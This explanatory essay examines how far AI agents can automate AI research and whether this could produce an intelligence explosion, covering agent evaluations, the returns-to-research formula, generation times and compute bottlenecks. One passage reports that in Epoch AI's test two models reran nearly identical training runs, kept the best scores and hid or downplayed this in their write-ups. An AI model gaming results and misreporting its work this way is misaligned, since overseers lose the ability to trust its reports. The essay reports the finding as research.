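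OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In October each researcher's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. An agent can be worth more than a colleague even if it can't do the colleague's whole job, because it is always available and one researcher can run many at once.

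### Two tests of whole projects

Short assignments do not show whether an agent can get from an open question to a sound answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it was built for.

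For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and dealt with every engineering obstacle, including crashing machines, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed for them. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents' hypotheses were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' first ideas.

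Both agents did badly at designing tests and deciding when to give up. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent used even half of its budget for the model. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

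Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires models to invent a method instead of writing a paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and no internet access. They had to devise a method that would beat a strong existing one for post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

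On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Sol seems to have copied older methods rather than inventing a new one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but they also fell short of its results because they struggled to make the method work. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

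The two studies cover only three research questions, and companies have released stronger models since. Both studies also set a high standard. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents six days to answer questions that people had spent months on, and Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, although many new training ideas fail, whoever proposes them. The results are good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace a strong research team, but weaker evidence about how they compare with an ordinary researcher given the same week and budget.

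### Choosing ideas and judging results

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. The pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

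This is a small change, and the evidence for it depends on people's memories of who thought of what. But it concerns research taste, the ability that agents had shown least. One pre-training researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in it for long.

Some evidence supports that doubt. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed or which next steps were worth taking, though only in some situations. A company could use this ability to rank a long list of proposals before spending compute on them. But ranking existing ideas is easier than finding a question worth asking, and a ranking can't produce anything better than the best idea already on the list.

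Agents seem to recognise bad research more easily than they improve it. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Part of the problem was that the AI reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight.

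If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train AI systems to do better research. The shadow evaluations can't show that AI reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

In Epoch AI's test, the agents also misreported their results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which can make a useless method look effective by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour and found no significant cases, so the behaviour may depend on the model or on how strongly the task rewards a high score. Where it occurs, people have to check every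 result, which takes up some of the time the agents save.

### Successes on well-defined problems

AI has done much better when a program can score each attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It has improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing.

In April 2026 Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher applied a similar approach to the AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel, and a program scored their methods by how well the trained model performed. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents did better than people, though the human effort they were compared with was limited.

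On PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one chip to improve a small language model. It may find its own data and use any training method, but it may not train on the test questions. In Clark's figures from May, the best agents scored about half as much as professional teams. The teams were not limited to ten hours and one chip, so the comparison understates how well the agents did.

OpenAI has given an agent a similar job in its own product development. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. Sol identified the training settings, chose the chips and ran the training script, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. An OpenAI employee later qualified the account. Even as first described, most of this work was running an experiment, and it required no new training method.

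Machine-written papers are harder to assess. Sakana AI's system, AI Scientist-v2, generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote them up. Its developers submitted three of its papers for blind review at a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, had a paper by its system Zochi accepted at a main conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

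Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Because AI can write papers cheaply, a developer can also submit many and mention only the accepted ones. METR (2026) is similarly concerned that, across research in general, people are more likely to report AI's successes than its failures, which makes it hard to generalise from the famous cases.

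### Whether AI does best where answers can be checked

A common explanation for these results is that AI succeeds where a computer can check the answer. It fits AI's mathematical proofs and the contrast between AlphaEvolve and the shadow evaluations. Reinforcement learning is a plausible mechanism, since it is easiest on such tasks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by the team behind the shadow evaluations, warns against concluding from progress on checkable tasks that automated research is near.

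Other evidence fits less well with the idea that agents do better on work that is easier to check. The agents failed on InnovationEval even though it had numerical scores. At OpenAI, agents did better at communication, which no program can fully grade, than at building software, which engineers can test. They had their lowest success rate on the code that serves models to users, which should be among the easiest work to check in OpenAI's breakdown.

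OpenAI's grading may explain part of this. A summary can pass if it is good enough, while serving code has to work inside a large system. But the quality of the feedback also matters. An agent trying to make a short program faster can time each version and keep any small gain. An agent testing a new training method has to wait for a training run, and the score depends partly on chance. A narrower explanation therefore fits better, namely that AI does best where it can test an idea quickly, get a clear answer and improve in small steps.

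It is unclear how much of AI R&D is like that. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of the work, such as making complex software more efficient and testing training experiments, reduces to software engineering. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and most expected AI that could solve the engineering tests of the time to speed up AI development significantly. In a reply to an Import AI reader, Clark says he expects some companies to move faster and need fewer people even if AI gets better only at engineering and research hardly improves.

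Agents have not mastered the engineering either. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving known measures. If most of it consists of improving known measures, their negative result matters less for forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

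### Whether many attempts can replace research taste

A company whose agents have poor taste could try to compensate by running more experiments. ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ran 1,773 experiments on designs for attention, the part of a language model that relates pieces of text to one another. According to AI Central's *Self-Improvement*, the system found 105 designs that matched or beat the best existing ones of their type in controlled tests. About one experiment in 17 succeeded, and each took an average of 11 GPU-hours.

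When experiments take this little time and compute, quantity can make up for a low success rate. If one idea in 100 works, 300 independent ideas have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work one time in ten, needs only 29 for the same chance, about a tenth as many. That difference matters much more when each experiment takes weeks on thousands of chips than when it takes an hour on one chip.

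The tests also have to be accurate. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, and its test passes all the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 60 ideas pass, and about 50 of those are bad. If the company tested 10,000 ideas of the same quality, about 600 would pass, and the same proportion would be bad. If better taste raised the number of good ideas in the original 1,000 to 100, about 145 would pass, and more than two-thirds of them would be good. Without better taste, the company needs more accurate tests, which are usually larger and more expensive.

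Running many agents also helps less if their ideas are alike. The agents in the shadow evaluations started from much the same hypotheses as the human authors, and thousands of copies of one model might keep proposing variations on a few themes. A search through existing options cannot find a procedure that is not among them. In a long-running contest to train a small model called NanoGPT as fast as possible, people cut the training time by 21% in October 2024 with Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the numbers inside a network. Agents have since beaten a human baseline in the same contest, but by searching through training configurations. ASI-ARCH is less limited to existing options because it generates its own hypotheses and chooses which range of designs to explore.

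Making many attempts can therefore replace much of the taste needed to speed up code or tune a small model. It is a poor substitute for taste when a company has to decide what to include in a three-month training run, because the company can make very few attempts and small tests may mislead it.

### From research intern to researcher

OpenAI's recent figures make its 2028 goal look reachable if the main obstacle is reliability on longer tasks. Between March and October, the ratio of successes to failures on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by a factor of 3.6. If it kept rising at that rate, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks by March 2028. Chan and colleagues refer to tentative extrapolations in which AI could do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

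Both projections start from work that people had already defined, and they give little indication of how much supervision the agents will need. In roughly the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The accounts of Codex's part in GPT-6.2 Astra are more relevant to whether AI can supply the questions and ideas itself, but they come from a few researchers describing a single model.

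## Diminishing returns to research

AI that could supply its own questions and ideas would still face the same obstacle as human researchers, which is that the easy discoveries tend to come first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that many fields have kept up a steady rate of progress only by employing more and more researchers. In their best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip was still doubling about every two years in the 2010s, as it had in the early 1970s, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers.

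AI research might escape this pattern because its product can do research. Better AI software lets a company run more automated researchers on the chips it already has, whereas a better variety of maize does not produce more plant breeders. Progress would then speed up if the supply of researchers grew faster than the number needed for each further improvement, and fade if it grew more slowly.

### The formula behind r

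Most estimates use a model of economic growth that Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × L^λ

- A is the level of the software, meaning how much a fixed amount of compute can achieve. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, because training a model to the level of GPT-2 came to need that much less compute.
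- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- L is research labour, the number of researchers at work.
- k is a constant that sets how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

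Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above 0, a fixed staff makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. The growth rate stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which is the pattern Bloom and colleagues found. In that steady state, A doubles λ/β times each time the research force doubles. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

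A field can need more and more researchers and still have a high r. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of researchers, which makes r about 5. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but the extra researchers more than made up for it.

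After full automation, the number of researchers depends on the software. If the stock of chips stays the same, L equals c × A, where c is the number of AI researchers that the chips could run when A was 1. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

growth rate of A = k × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero, so the software improves by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, each improvement brings too few extra researchers to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress slows.

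Suppose λ is 1. If r is 1.5, then β is 2/3 and the exponent λ − β is 1/3. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so the next doubling takes about 0.79 times as long. The series 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.5 + … adds up to just under 5, so infinitely many doublings would take less than five times as long as the first. If r is instead 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before.

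The differences soon become very large. The table below assumes that the first doubling takes four and a half months, the recent pace.

| r (with λ = 1) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | about 9 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 17 days | 20 months |

If r is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating, but it could still be rapid for a while, because automation might also enlarge the research force all at once. Suppose automation made research ten times as fast overnight and r was then 0.8. The first doubling would take two weeks. The first 13 doublings would take about 20 months, compared with almost five years at the recent pace, and by then progress would have slowed nearly to its old rate.

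### What the formula leaves out

No real quantity can double infinitely many times in two years. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

The formula also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so an infinite L would make A infinite immediately. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) objects that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists originally tested Jones's model on economies in which inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times over within a few years. The economist Phil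 Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of the software limits how much extra researchers can contribute. This version avoids the implication of instant infinite progress but is harder to fit to data.

Another assumption is that the research force grows in proportion to A. This is exactly true if every software improvement reduces the compute needed to run AI, because a company can then run twice as many copies when A doubles. But improvements in training efficiency let a company train a cleverer model with the same compute, and it is unclear how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. As Ho and Whitfill put it, infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve little. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, the formula understates the feedback. However, if A measured intelligence instead of efficiency, its past growth would probably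 look much slower, which would lower r.

Finally, the formula contains no chips for experiments and no training data, so it implicitly assumes that neither runs short.

### How researchers have estimated r

In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether this feedback would lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report and an earlier survey of methods as evidence that ideas get harder to find in AI software, as they do in farming and chip-making. Progress by a fixed number of human researchers would therefore not accelerate, so any acceleration would have to come from AI's contribution to research.

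Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, for example, they counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. They used a Bayesian method because these estimates included only one average growth rate per field, not the yearly data needed to fit a curve. They started with a wide range of possible values for the exponents and gave more weight to those that fitted the observed growth.

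The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. After full automation, progress would fade quickly if r were 0.38 and accelerate sharply if it were 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers, by dividing software growth by input growth as Cunningham and colleagues do. They used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted compute growth by two-thirds and staff growth by one-third, because about two-thirds of OpenAI's research budget went on compute. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year. The continuous growth rates were then 1.1 a year for software and 1.15 for inputs, which gives an r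 just under Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1.

The estimate of r depends heavily on the rate of software progress, which researchers know poorly. With the other inputs unchanged, r is 0.8 if efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, 1.6 if it grows slightly more than sixfold, the rate Chan and colleagues use, and 2 if it grows tenfold. A company that knows its own rate of software progress could narrow this range considerably. All these values describe a period when the number of chips was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed stock of chips could cut each of their estimates to about a third, which would put them all below 1.

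### From r to a tenfold acceleration

Calculating how quickly progress would accelerate requires λ and β separately, not just their ratio. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, this takes about 17 months, the source of their widely quoted figure of a year and a half.

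A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although larger teams usually duplicate more work. In Jones's model, λ is at most 1, and Ho and Whitfill themselves call the values above 1 in earlier estimates unrealistic. They think the data are too poor to determine either exponent well but hope that the ratio is more reliable.

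A lower λ makes a considerable difference even if r stays the same. All three rows in the next table use an r of about 1.39, the value implied by Chan and colleagues' averages.

| λ | β | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | about 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | about 15 million-fold | 44 months |

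With a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes only six months longer, but software has to improve ten times as much, so r has to stay above 1 over a much wider range of improvement. With a λ of 0.5, software would have to become millions of times as efficient, and it might well reach a physical limit first. Acceleration would still begin in all three cases, because r is above 1, but with a λ of 1 or 0.5 it is much more likely to stall before progress is ten times as fast.

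### Weaknesses in the data

The estimates of r share several faults, some of which could make them too high and others too low. The fault most likely to make them too high is that companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period the data cover. Some software improvements help only at large scale, so part of the measured return may be a return to compute. In that case, r would be lower in a company whose stock of chips hardly grew.

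Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which software improvements help only until the software has caught up with the available training compute. After that, even a brilliant new method doesn't help until the company trains larger models. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms without producing much better AI.

The same history has a more hopeful interpretation. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, though past data cannot show whether they would find any.

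Other faults in the estimates probably make r too low. Counting only papers on language models misses useful work in neighbouring fields. The transformer's "residual connections", for instance, which carry information past some of a network's layers, draw heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only AI companies' inputs misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would reduce the measured growth of inputs. If software doubled six times while inputs doubled five times, r would be 1.2, but if inputs had doubled only four times, r would be 1.5. Ho and Whitfill add that academic ideas may matter less than this suggests, because it is often unclear whether they will work at the scale of a frontier model. Most estimates also leave out post-training and the tools that companies build around models, both of which have brought large gains.

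The data on output have different problems. The estimates assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. They also measure how much the compute needed to train a model has fallen, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the compute needed to run a model. Nobody knows whether research has had similar returns in reducing the two.

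Companies' growing use of AI agents also complicates newer estimates. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their calculation because they thought it was still a small part of research spending. But if agents accounted for even 5% of OpenAI's research spending and their use kept growing at that pace, total research inputs would be growing about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Unless software progress had sped up too, the estimated return to research would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

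Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to get better evidence that could be inexpensive. They propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their chips, or both. The answers would be opinions, but they would directly concern the effect of adding researchers, which counts of papers measure only indirectly.

### Ord on the time around the loop

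Even with a reliable value of r, the formula would not be a good guide to the most extreme scenarios. It treats improvement as continuous, but companies improve their software in rounds. Researchers must find an improvement and train or install it before it can help them find the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He argues that the generation time determines whether ability could pass every finite level before some fixed date.

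If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The rise therefore cannot become vertical, however large the gains are. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

A vertical rise requires rounds of improvement to shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all fit into two years, but the total length of rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on grows without limit. If rounds shrink quickly enough, adding the same amount each time would be enough for a vertical rise.

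An old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. Suppose that AI does all the work of designing faster chips, and that the first doubling of chip speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, chip speed becomes infinite after four years. In reality, Bloom and colleagues found that chip-makers have needed more and more researchers, and factories also need time to produce each new generation of chips.

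Improving the software in rounds rather than continuously greatly slows growth in the earlier example, where r was 1.5. Under the continuous formula, the software is about 19,000 times as efficient as at the start after 21 months, and growth becomes vertical after about 22 months. If the company could put its improvements to use only once a month, the software would be about 170 times as efficient after 21 months, and if only every three months, about 33 times. In both cases the percentage gain per round would keep rising, so growth would be faster than exponential but never vertical.

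Ord thinks growth of this kind is much more likely than a vertical rise, because generation times probably cannot shrink towards zero. Rewriting the instructions and tools that surround a model can take seconds, but this changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would soon run out. Better methods of pre-training take months to develop, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

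In one path that Ord finds especially plausible, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain and speeds up as AI takes over and shortens the rounds. It settles at a faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. This would be far less dramatic than the formula implies, but Ord does not consider it safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, society would still have to deal with a decade's progress every year.

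The analysis also implies that a value of r measured over a few doublings, either above or below 1, cannot prove whether growth will become vertical, because that depends on how the loop behaves over all the later doublings too. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their rounds of pre-training and reinforcement learning take. Those times would be easier to measure than r and would show whether the loop was getting faster.

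### The threshold before full automation

All the estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all AI research. In 2026 people still did much of the work, so doubling software efficiency did not double the research force. Cunningham and colleagues' model, which gave a milder result than Naam's calculation, also covers this partly automated stage. It treats research effort as a mixture of human labour, AI labour and experiments, and shows how much that effort must rise with each gain in AI ability for progress to sustain itself.

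In their model, a 1% improvement in software efficiency raises an AI system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 0.065 points. If the return to research is 1, research effort has to rise by 1% for each 1% improvement to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. Each additional ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

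Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% a point by comparing two models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to a compound gain of 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

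Even 9% is probably too high, because staff may exaggerate their gains and research needs chips as well as labour. If research output grew as the square root of labour, a fourfold uplift in labour would only double output, or about 4% per point.

Newer figures are closer to the threshold. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift, three times the March figure. If Anthropic's models gained about nine ECI points in those seven months, in line with the industry's best scores, uplift grew by about 13% per point, or about 6% with the same square-root adjustment for chips. But METR gave the October polls little weight, and Anthropic's models may have improved faster than the industry's best scores, which would make the gain per point smaller.

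The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research, r. Chan and colleagues' averages imply an r of 1.39, at which each point would have to bring only 11% more research effort. At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.9, the threshold would be 8%, so even the earlier gain of 9% would have been enough. At an r of 0.8, it would be 19%. The public data therefore cannot establish that AI development was below the threshold in 2026, though on the most cautious reading it was far below.

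Cunningham and Whitfill, who both worked on the model, acknowledge this. In a July note for METR (2026), they called the numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and compute, but did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They and their co-authors think the loop is getting stronger, partly because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

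The 15% threshold also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which a company can spend on more chips, better data and more staff. With this added feedback, a company could keep accelerating even if each ECI point increased research effort by less than 15%. But it is slower than software feedback because someone has to build the chips and data centres first.

A company that crossed the threshold could also fall back below it. AI agents may make the easiest improvements quickly and then find fewer and fewer, a pattern that Cunningham and the METR researcher Manish Shetty have modelled as picking apples from a tree. Some parts of the software have little room left to improve. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code could at most double its speed.

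## Whether experiments and training time limit the speed-up

The formula behind r includes researchers but not the computers they need. A company that automated its research staff could have millions of AI researchers sharing a stock of chips that had hardly grown. Most ideas for improving a model need to be tested on those chips, so adding researchers might only make the wait for them longer.

Sceptics conclude that a shortage of compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. Others reply that a company with plenty of researchers could plan its experiments better and so run fewer. The two sides disagree about how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma).

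### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

A standard formula in economics combines the two inputs:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort, the combined input that improves the software.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, roughly its share of the research budget at the start.
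- σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input holds back the whole.

Suppose K, L and F all start at 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and the company multiplies its researchers by 100 without adding chips. If σ is 2, the exponent on L is 1/2, and 100 to that power is 10. Research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and effort becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), which is just under 2.

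| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, and the ceiling is lower when compute has more weight. If that weight is two-thirds, roughly compute's share of OpenAI's research budget, the ceiling falls from 16 times to about 5 times when σ is 0.8, and from 2 times to 1.5 times when σ is 0.5. A ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but research that suddenly ran 16 times as fast would still make years of progress in months until ideas became too hard to find.

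Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software would improve explosively after AI had replaced human researchers. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so r would have to exceed 3 if compute's weight were two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

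### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from fewer than 30 yearly observations of four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and the size of the response gives σ.

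They ran the calculation first with the amount of research compute as the input, and then with the number of "near-frontier" experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute in the company's largest training runs.

| Data | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
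| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under the raw-compute estimate, a hundred times as many researchers would raise research effort about 35-fold if the inputs had equal weight, whereas under the −0.10 estimate they would add almost nothing.

In a simplified example, the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much compute per employee. This suggests that the company readily substitutes compute for labor, with a σ of 2. But if the company's largest training run has also grown 100-fold, each employee has enough compute for the same number of full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The company has kept buying the same number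 of experiments per employee despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The raw-compute estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. They describe their alternative results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. At 0.89, a hundredfold increase in researchers would raise effort only about sevenfold.

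The near-frontier estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to measure the effect of. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

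The ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training, and an error by the same factor every year would not change σ. But if the 90% estimate is right, a company could do little to relieve a shortage of compute for experiments by cutting back its final runs. Moving the last 10% to experiments would give them only 11% more compute, whereas a company that started with a quarter of its compute in experiments could quadruple it.

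### How large a useful experiment has to be

The choice between the two estimates depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If tests on small models reliably show what will work in large ones, a company can keep its tests small, and raw compute is the better measure. If only tests near full size are informative, experiments need more compute with each new generation of models.

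More efficient software would not by itself relieve the shortage of compute. A method that halves the compute needed for training also halves what each experiment needs, but it lets the company double the effective size of its next model. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model, the company can run no more of them than before.

The small tests that already work don't ease the shortage of compute for experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of full size, the company can run 1,000 experiments with the compute of one full-size run, but human researchers already had this advantage. As the number of AI researchers grows, the shortage would ease only if they kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller runs.

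The best evidence that small tests can predict the results of large runs comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers add data and compute. Researchers fit such a formula to a series of small runs and extend it to a run too expensive to repeat. Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws published in 2020 and 2022 as evidence that extrapolation from very small runs is already possible, and think more research could plausibly improve it. These laws cover pre-training, but those for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether small tests work as well there.

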